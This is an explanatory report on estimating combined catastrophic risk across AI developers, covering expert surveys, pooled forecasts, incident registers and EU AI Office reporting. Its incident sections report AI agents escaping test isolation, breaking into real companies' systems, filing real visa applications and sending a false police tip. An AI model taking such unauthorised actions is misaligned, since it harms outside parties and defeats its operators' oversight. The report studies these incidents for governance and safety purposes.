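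A developer would also have to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival guards it. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A competitor would have had far less data. Anthropic redacted much of what it had shown METR, partly because publishing what drives its progress could give rivals "a roadmap", co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

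There is a legal difficulty too. GovAI imagines a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable anyway.

A developer can also act without waiting for its rivals. HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic* reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the step precautionary. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on what the other developers do during the delay.

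### Fixed dates, disclosure and ceilings

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date. Anthropic already does this in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it defines by what a team could do without the model, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If two developers use that baseline, neither can count the risk added by the other's newer models as part of it.

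Measuring from a fixed date doesn't stop the total risk from growing, though. If eight developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the original 1%, each can report a 10% rise over 2023, even though the total is now 1.8%. Somebody has to compare the fixed baseline with all the models together. The Frontier Model Forum also objects that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage and may be impossible to sustain without industry-wide or international rules. It suggests instead that developers match the strictness of the current ecosystem and share enough about their safeguards to make that possible. This would discourage any developer from being less strict than the others, but the overall standard could still fall.

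Disclosure is less demanding for developers. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes. Anthropic must publish more if it finds the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these reports as a way for the company to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable.

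Both companies decide for themselves when the duty applies. It never applies under a rule like Meta's, because a developer that includes the comparison with competitors in its definition of danger has no adjustment to announce.

An absolute ceiling would stop the drift. A limit of 1.5% on the total would rule out the fifth release in the table, which would take the risk to 1.61%. Anthropic's earlier policy set such a ceiling in words, but only for its own models. A ceiling for all developers needs an outside body that can refuse releases. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. How to divide the permitted total among developers is a separate problem.

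### What each developer would need to report

An aggregate account could reveal the drift before anyone agreed on a ceiling, if developers reported a few things in the same form.

The account would need each developer's absolute risk after safeguards, as a range, for a stated harm and period. Anthropic comes closest to supplying this. It publishes a report every three to six months that analyses the remaining absolute risk for each threat. However, it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it, so its conclusions would need restating before anyone could compare them with another company's.

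Each developer would also have to state its baseline and the baseline's date, and give a second estimate of marginal risk against a baseline from a date shared by all developers. Otherwise, a fall in reported marginal risk could mean either that the developer's model is safer or that a competitor's model is more dangerous.

Finally, the developer would report every decision to weaken a safeguard or release a model that it based partly on a competitor's model. The notice would identify the competitor's model, describe the safeguard before and after, and estimate the change in risk. Notices would also have to cover models already on the market, because a developer can loosen a filter without releasing anything new. If eight dated notices each estimated a 10% rise over the previous level, whoever kept the account could multiply the increases and find that the risk had more than doubled. They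 couldn't calculate the total if the notices described each increase only as "not meaningful".

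## Estimating risk for the whole industry from expert surveys and pooled forecasts

Adding up risk company by company requires comparable estimates from every developer, and so far only Anthropic comes close to supplying one. The alternative is to ask informed people to estimate the total directly. Someone who estimates the chance that AI from any company causes a catastrophe by 2030 can allow in one number for shared faults, attackers who switch models and dangers that no company has assessed. That number is hard to check because readers can't see how the forecaster reached it or trace a mistake to one company's estimate, as they could with a sum.

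### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This clears up misunderstandings without pressuring experts to defer to the most senior among them. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

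The researchers sorted AI risk into 24 areas, from discrimination to weapons. For each area they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that could occur in the five years to 2030. One expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 35 on substantial, 15 on severe and 10 on catastrophic.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage such as a global collapse of democracy. These thresholds are far higher than those in California's SB 53. The financial threshold is also much easier to meet than the human one, because together they equate one death with $100,000 in losses. A high figure could therefore mostly reflect expensive events. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already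 cost more than that every year.

Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was above 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 5% in all 24 and still above 10% in five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

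The table covers the five areas with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Area | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

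The gap between the scenarios doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different measures. The estimates are also conditional on each scenario, so a government that wanted an overall forecast would need to know how likely each scenario is.

### Why the 24 figures don't make a total

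Adding the five business-as-usual figures in the table gives 90%. Adding all 24 gives at least about 250%, which cannot be a probability. The formula for independent risks gives 93% or more, but it would also be wrong to report that the experts consider a catastrophe nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

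Adding the six developers' separate risks at least gave the right expected number of catastrophes, even if the risks were connected, but adding the risks from these areas doesn't, because the areas overlap. For example, a race between companies might lead one of them to release a model too early, regulators might fail to notice, and the model might help a group build a biological weapon. Experts could count that one disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say that a case of AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the last two.

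The figures also come from different sets of experts, because each expert rated only the areas they claimed to know. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Adding the 24 figures would therefore combine a set of beliefs that no one in the study necessarily holds.

Taken at face value, the averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the highest single figure. The researchers could have got much closer to a total by also asking for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe.

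Even that answer would cover more than the frontier developers, because specialised AI systems and the companies that use them also contribute to discrimination, unemployment and environmental harm. An estimate of the total risk from frontier developers would need a narrower question, such as the chance that any of their models contributes to an event that kills at least 1,000 people within five years.

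### Who answered and how much they disagreed

The panel may worry about AI more than experts in general do. The researchers traced 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited, about one in five, completed the survey. The rest of the panel seems to have been self-nominated through a public form or recruited through professional networks. People who are alarmed about AI have more reason to volunteer, and experts may be especially concerned about their own fields. Most of the panel (79%) came from North America or Europe, and only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies, where people know the most about unreleased models.

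Knowing a subject also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a strong forecasting record. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments counted only events that killed around 800 million people, which partly explains why their estimates differ from the study's. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is wide for a government, because a 2% risk and a 20% risk would justify very different measures.

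The experts also disagreed much more than the averages suggest. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates must have varied far more widely. With about 120 raters, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, which is more than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered well under the average and a minority far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest at the extremes.

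Suppose four-fifths of a panel put the risk at 5% and one-fifth put it at 85%. The average is 21%, which nobody on the panel estimated, and the median is 5%. A report that gave only one of these numbers would hide the panel's split into two camps.

The study did reveal that disagreement, and repeating the survey could show whether expert opinion is changing. The researchers recommend doing so as AI capabilities change. The experts answered before the 2026 security breach that led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety framework.

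### Forecasts under the EU Code of Practice

Developers have information that outside experts lack, including their training plans and the test results of unreleased models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to use this information for forecasting. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, reproduces the final text.

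Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, a company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. A *tier* is a level of danger that the company defines, mainly by what a model can do. The company makes an estimate for each *systemic risk* (the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models) for which it has set tiers. If its best model has reached the second tier for chemical weapons, it might forecast that a later model will pass that tier between mid-2027 and early 2028, or give a 30% chance that this happens by the end of 2027. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

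The text allows companies to use joint forecasts but doesn't require it. Their estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The phrase "take into account" suggests that a joint forecast can inform a company's estimate but can't replace it, since the company still has to make and justify a forecast for its own models. The measure doesn't specify how to combine forecasts, who should do it or whether anyone should publish the result.

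A bigger obstacle is that each company defines its own tiers. One company's next tier for chemical weapons might cover models that help amateurs make a known agent, while another's might cover models that help specialists invent a new one. An average of the two forecast dates would not be a forecast of either event. The question also changes when a company passes a tier, because its next forecast is about the tier above.

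A forecast pooled from signatories would also leave out some important developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to apply the code consistently. On 27 March 2026, participants considered ways to estimate when AI systems might reach more dangerous levels of capability, including combining different companies' forecasts into an industry-wide estimate, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, an account from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

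At the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed monitoring how people use released models. It also discussed the clauses that let companies respond to a rival's unsafe release, and told companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no further work on joint forecasts.

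### How a pooled forecast could work

A workable pool would start with every company answering the same question about the same event. For example, each could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, it will have a model that helps untrained people complete a fixed set of tasks involved in making a known chemical weapon. The question would have to specify whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's two statements about automated research in November 2026 differed on this point.

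A neutral body would then collect the answers privately. It could run a second round, as in the Delphi method, showing each company the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their plans, so companies should send their estimates to that body rather than to each other.

The body would have to choose the right way to combine them. Suppose six companies put their own chances of having such a model by the end of 2027 at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The chance that at least one company gets there is 69% if their progress is independent, and it can't be below 40%. Companies that use similar methods and chips tend to advance together, which would bring the figure closer to 40%. The average of the six forecasts, 17%, is too low because each company is forecasting a different event.

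Averaging makes sense only when everyone is forecasting the same event, so the body should also ask each company for the chance that any developer reaches that point by the end of 2027. It could then compare these answers with the companies' forecasts for themselves. If most companies put the chance for any developer at 25% while one puts its own chance at 40%, either that company is overconfident or the others don't know how far ahead it is. The body could ask that company to share its evidence in confidence.

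Companies might also skew their answers, giving a late date to avoid regulation or an early one to help raise money. The body could discourage this by scoring each forecast once the date has passed and giving more weight to companies with better records. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an event happens, a company that gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09, and one that gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64. A useful record would take years to build, though, because each company would make only a few forecasts a year.

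The published version could give the median, the range, the number of companies and their main assumptions, but leave out individual answers. With only six companies, even publishing an average would let each one subtract its own answer and work out the average of the other five. In a pool of two, each company would learn its rival's answer exactly. Rounding the figures would make these calculations less precise.

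A pooled forecast would warn a government earlier than most of the companies could individually. In this example, five of the six put their own chance at 20% or less, so a government that heard from only one of them would probably conclude that it had time. The pooled forecast would show that at least one such model is quite likely by the end of 2027, which would be a good reason to tighten controls on chemical ingredients now. If every company moved its date a year earlier between two rounds, the government would know that the whole industry had sped up.

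The companies forecast only what their models will be able to do, but outside experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without those capabilities. Suppose they put the chance of a chemical attack that kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2028 at 3% if some company has such a model by the end of 2027, and at 1% if none does. With a 69% chance of such a model, the overall risk is about 2.4%. If the companies' progress is so closely linked that the 69% falls to 40%, the risk is 1.8%. But if the 69% is right and the experts' 3% should be 20%, the risk is about 14%. In this example, disagreement among the experts matters much more than how the companies' forecasts are combined.

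## Shared risk and incident registers across developers

A register records what current models have done or nearly done, rather than forecasting what future models might do. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, whose own tally is over 80.

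### The incidents at four developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to search its own records, as it explained nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

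Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In these tests, a model hunts for hidden data on a simulated network. According to the instructions, the machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. All three incidents involved tests by Irregular, an outside testing firm, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

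The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* confirms that the January test was also Irregular's.

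| Developer | Date of event | What happened | Stated cause or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April 2026 | Models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents | A misconfiguration left Irregular's tests connected to the internet |
| Google | May 2026 | A Gemini model was behind a breach, which Google took about four months to confirm | The case arose in an Irregular test |
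| OpenAI | July 2026 | Models left an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's live systems | The models exploited an unknown software flaw |
| Meta | Disclosed between July and October 2026 | An agent took unauthorised actions | Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular |

The shared contractor in the earlier example of four rivals now has a real counterpart. Three of these four developers had trouble in tests involving the same firm, while OpenAI's case had a different cause. It isn't clear that the same fault caused all three cases. Anthropic said many factors had contributed and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

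### What one entry would contain

An entry needs enough detail for other developers to recognise the same weakness in their own systems, without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack. An entry for Anthropic's most serious case might look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event or threat | An agent broke into a real company during a security test |
| Model class | Frontier model, running without the cyber safeguards of the released product |
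| Cause | The test network had internet access by mistake; an outside firm supplied the test |
| Safeguard that failed | Network isolation; monitoring also missed the event at the time |
| Severity | The agent took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data at one organisation |
| Near miss or harm | Harm to an outside party |
| Fix | Pause testing, check suppliers' networks, monitor transcripts more closely |

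An entry can also describe a threat that hasn't caused an incident yet, such as several developers relying on one testing firm whose networks none of them has checked. Such an entry would give the threat's estimated likelihood and name someone responsible for reducing it.

The near-miss field is harder to fill in than it looks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A *control near miss* is an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

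Under these definitions, an event can be a full incident without hurting anyone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Officials processed none of them, so the damage was slight even though the operator's controls had failed. A register entry should therefore record separately whether the controls failed and whether anyone was harmed.

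The agencies also exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads. That exclusion makes sense for studying agents that overstep on their own, but a register of all catastrophic risk would have to include misuse too.

Severity has no common scale. The guidance tells each organisation to set its own scores and leaves severity scoring for future work. Until a shared scale exists, each entry should state the facts (systems reached, people affected, money lost) so that someone can later grade every case the same way. Participants at a US government workshop in May asked for common report formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

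### From a report to an alert

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. If a shared register had existed then, Anthropic could have filed an entry for each incident on 24 July, giving the dates it occurred, was discovered and was reported.

The registrar then replaces names with codes instead of deleting them, so that readers can match entries from different companies that involve the same supplier. Anthropic becomes Developer C and Irregular becomes Supplier 4, and both keep those codes in every later entry. The registrar must also remove unusual details, such as the roughly 9,000 internet-facing systems that one model scanned, because a reader could compare them with press reports. With only a few developers, rivals may still guess who filed an entry.

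Next, the registrar checks whether the register already contains the same event, perhaps reported by the victim or a government tester. If not, the registrar looks for entries with the same supplier, cause or failed safeguard. A single entry can justify an alert if other developers use the same supplier.

The alert goes to every developer that has used Supplier 4. It explains that a test described as offline had a live internet connection, and asks developers to check the isolation themselves before the next run and search old transcripts for outside contact. Each developer must reply by a set date, saying that it found a problem, found none or hasn't looked. In July, Anthropic encouraged other companies to do similar reviews, but nobody had to reply.

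An alert on 24 July would have reached rivals only six days before Anthropic publicly named Irregular on 30 July. The compulsory reply might have mattered more, because a direct question in late July could have prompted Google to search earlier. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm its May breach.

A near miss reported in the spring would have helped most. If any customer had noticed the live connection in February, before a model misused it, an alert could have prevented the later incidents. But nobody seems to have noticed the problem in January, when Anthropic's first incident happened, so it could not have been shared through a register then. Irregular should also be able to file entries, because a supplier may see a fault in several customers' tests when each customer sees only its own.

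A cluster of entries involving one supplier doesn't prove that the supplier is unusually risky. If Irregular built 80% of a developer's cybersecurity tests, four unrelated incidents would all fall in its tests by chance 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it built only 20%, the chance would be less than 0.2%. The register therefore needs to record how many tests each supplier runs, including those without incidents.

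### The Frontier Model Forum and model copying

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing channel between developers. Its six large members don't include SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, or any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

In April 2026 it became public that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum's information sharing to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which a competitor collects a model's answers without permission and trains a cheaper imitation on them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

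Pooled records are well suited to detecting copying because each company sees only part of the activity. Someone who spreads requests across three services may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. Companies could compare account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour, as one Washington think tank has proposed. But fear of antitrust law has limited even this work. The Forum's executive director testified that members had been cautious about discussing how to identify copying and had not discussed how to counter it.

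Companies also have an unusually good reason to report copying, because they are its victims. US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. In the Hugging Face and Irregular cases, by contrast, the developer's own model did the damage, and a frank report might help someone sue. A channel that works for copying may therefore not receive reports of members' own failures.

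### Public databases and risk registers

Other collections are open to more people but contain less private information.

| Collection | Who contributes | What it records | Does it estimate total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Safety information and signs of model copying, mostly unpublished | No public estimate |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may submit; editors review | Reported harms and near harms, mostly from the news | No |
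| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software gathers news reports | Incidents and hazards in the press | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Researchers, from published documents | Types of risk, sorted by cause and subject | No |
| UK cross-economy AI risk register | Government, with regulators | Planned as one list of AI risks across sectors | No published estimate |

The two news-based collections can include only incidents that become public. They could not have listed Anthropic's January incident until September. They can more easily record harm from products in use, because customers and journalists can see it without a company's help.

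The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks rather than events. It began in 2024 with more than 700 risks from 43 existing frameworks, and classifies each one by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The 24 areas in the Delphi study correspond to the repository's categories. A developer could use the repository to check for risks missing from its own framework, but the number of documents that mention a risk does not measure how likely it is.

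The British government proposed a cross-economy AI risk register in a 2023 white paper so that regulators in different sectors could work from one list. It later promised to consult on the register but does not appear to have published a finished version.

Britain has a general National Risk Register, which covers dangers from floods to terrorism. It classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The register scores each risk for likelihood and impact but doesn't add the risks together. Adding them would be awkward because the register assesses malicious risks over two years and most others over five.

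### The September cooperation and the airlines

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, NDTV Profit reported. He did not announce a shared register.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could require members to file incident reports in a common format, but setting standards would not by itself pool those reports.

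Aviation shows why rivals should share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

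Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which operates outside the airlines and takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, combine several reports of one event into a single record and send out alerts about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally doesn't punish someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. That protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

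A second programme, started in 2007, pools safety reports and data from routine flights across dozens of airlines. The non-profit MITRE, which doesn't compete with the airlines, handles the data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings with the industry's without seeing any named rival's figure. Because the pool includes ordinary flights, analysts can calculate how often problems occur per flight as well as count incidents.

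Lehane's comparison with airlines therefore holds for the principle of sharing reports but not for the arrangements needed to do it, since the three AI companies had announced no neutral analyst, no protection for people who report and no common count of test runs. Meta, whose incident also involved Irregular, wasn't one of the three. AI companies also have more reason than airlines to fear that a shared report will help an attacker, because a full account of how an AI agent broke into a company could serve as instructions.

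### Missing incidents and duplicate ones

Every count from a register would leave out incidents that nobody noticed or reported, and would count some others more than once.

Many incidents go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that when Anthropic first disclosed the breaches, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government website 84 days after it happened.

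Developers may also decide that an event doesn't qualify for reporting, or that reporting it is too risky. Hoefer notes that a candid record of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and voluntary disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends including near misses and testing legal protection for companies that report early.

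A developer that searches harder for incidents will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't search. Each developer should therefore report how many transcripts it searched and what it searched for. If it finds twice as many incidents after searching ten times as many transcripts, its models may be no worse than before.

To avoid duplicates, a shared register first needs a rule for what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three incidents, but they involved six test runs, and one malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems. A register could record these as three entries, six or more than 15, depending on its rule. The problem grows with the number of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands, some of which happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic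 Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The register could give each chain of events one number, attach every report to it, and count provoked behaviour separately.

Good matching also lets the registrar estimate how many incidents are missing from the register. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, outsiders such as victims and government testers report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers then reported two-thirds of the outsiders' incidents. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true number is about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20), of which ten are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If the registrar recognises only 15 of the 20 matches, the estimate rises to 80. The method also assumes that the lists are independent. Large incidents tend to appear on both, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

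Calculating catastrophic risk from incidents also requires an estimate of how likely each one was to lead to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes similar estimates for serious reactor faults, judging the chance that each could have gone on to damage the core. If experts gave each of 50 entries in an AI incident register a one in 1,000 chance of having led to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.05. If ten entries were duplicates, it would be 0.04, and if the remaining 40 were only a third of the real incidents, it would be 0.12. The one in 1,000 figure is the least reliable part of this calculation, because nobody has a detailed model of how an AI agent's failure could grow into a catastrophe.

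## How the European AI Office collects reports and could combine them

Companies choose whether to contribute to a shared register, but the EU AI Act requires developers to report some events to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Most of the large Western developers have also promised to send the Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. The Office therefore receives risk assessments from several competing developers, which contain much of the information needed to assess their combined risk.

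### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Article 55 of the Act requires any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

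The Act requires a company to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and hand it over if the Office asks. It doesn't require the company to send a safety report before release. Companies send reports regularly under the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duties but can show in another way that it meets them.

| What the Office receives | Basis | When |
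|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the systemic risk criteria | Act, Article 52 | Within two weeks |
| Safety framework | Code, Commitment 1 | Finished within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees and has an interim report |
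| Updated Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | When the case for release weakens, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |
| Serious incident report | Act, Article 55(1)(c); Code, Commitment 9 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; within 2 to 15 days under the Code |

The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the points at which it will test a model, and who is responsible for each risk. It must include at least one tier that none of the company's models has reached. The Office receives the document without redactions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

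The Model Report applies that framework to a particular model. It describes the model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards, and gives the results of tests and any outside evaluations. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. Under the Code, the company should judge the risks together as well as individually, so the Office should receive an overall judgment of each model's risk, though not necessarily as a number.

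The most useful part of the report for adding up risk across companies covers changes that affect other developers. A developer has to tell the Office if its model changes the wider risk landscape, for instance because the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. If one company reports that a new training method had this effect, the Office could ask the others whether they are adopting it too. It might then find a source of risk that several companies share before anything went wrong.

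### Incident deadlines and the near-miss field

The Act defines a *serious incident* by its consequences: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds reporting deadlines and a category for cybersecurity breaches.

| Consequence | First report under the Code |
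|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they don't limit how long detection takes. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to notice the false police tip. After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after the resolution.

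The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information required by the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A company gives the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, its own response and the root cause. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the fear of lawsuits.

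Under the Code, a company is also expected to report patterns from its monitoring of the model that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. Suppose a model helps an intruder shut down a water plant. The company would report the incident within two days, and could add later that it had blocked 30 similar requests in the preceding month. The blocked requests would give the Office a much better idea of how often people attempt such attacks than the successful one alone. If the Office received similar figures from several companies, it could start to estimate how many attempts are made for each one that succeeds.

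The Office learns of near misses only when a company includes them in a report of a serious incident. A company that blocks every attempt has no serious incident to report, so the Office may know least about the companies with the best safeguards. It would then underestimate the number of attempts per success.

### Requests, tests, restrictions and fines

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

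The AI Office can request documents and other information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can test a model itself if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can then require the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

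A security executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects more orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

The power to test models matters most for an aggregate account because it is the only power that could produce results the companies had not prepared themselves. In May, before this power took effect, the Commission depended on invitations. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. The EU eventually tested Mythos, but only after months of delay following US export control orders. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU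 official told AFP this could happen again. So a legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee prompt access to one developed abroad.

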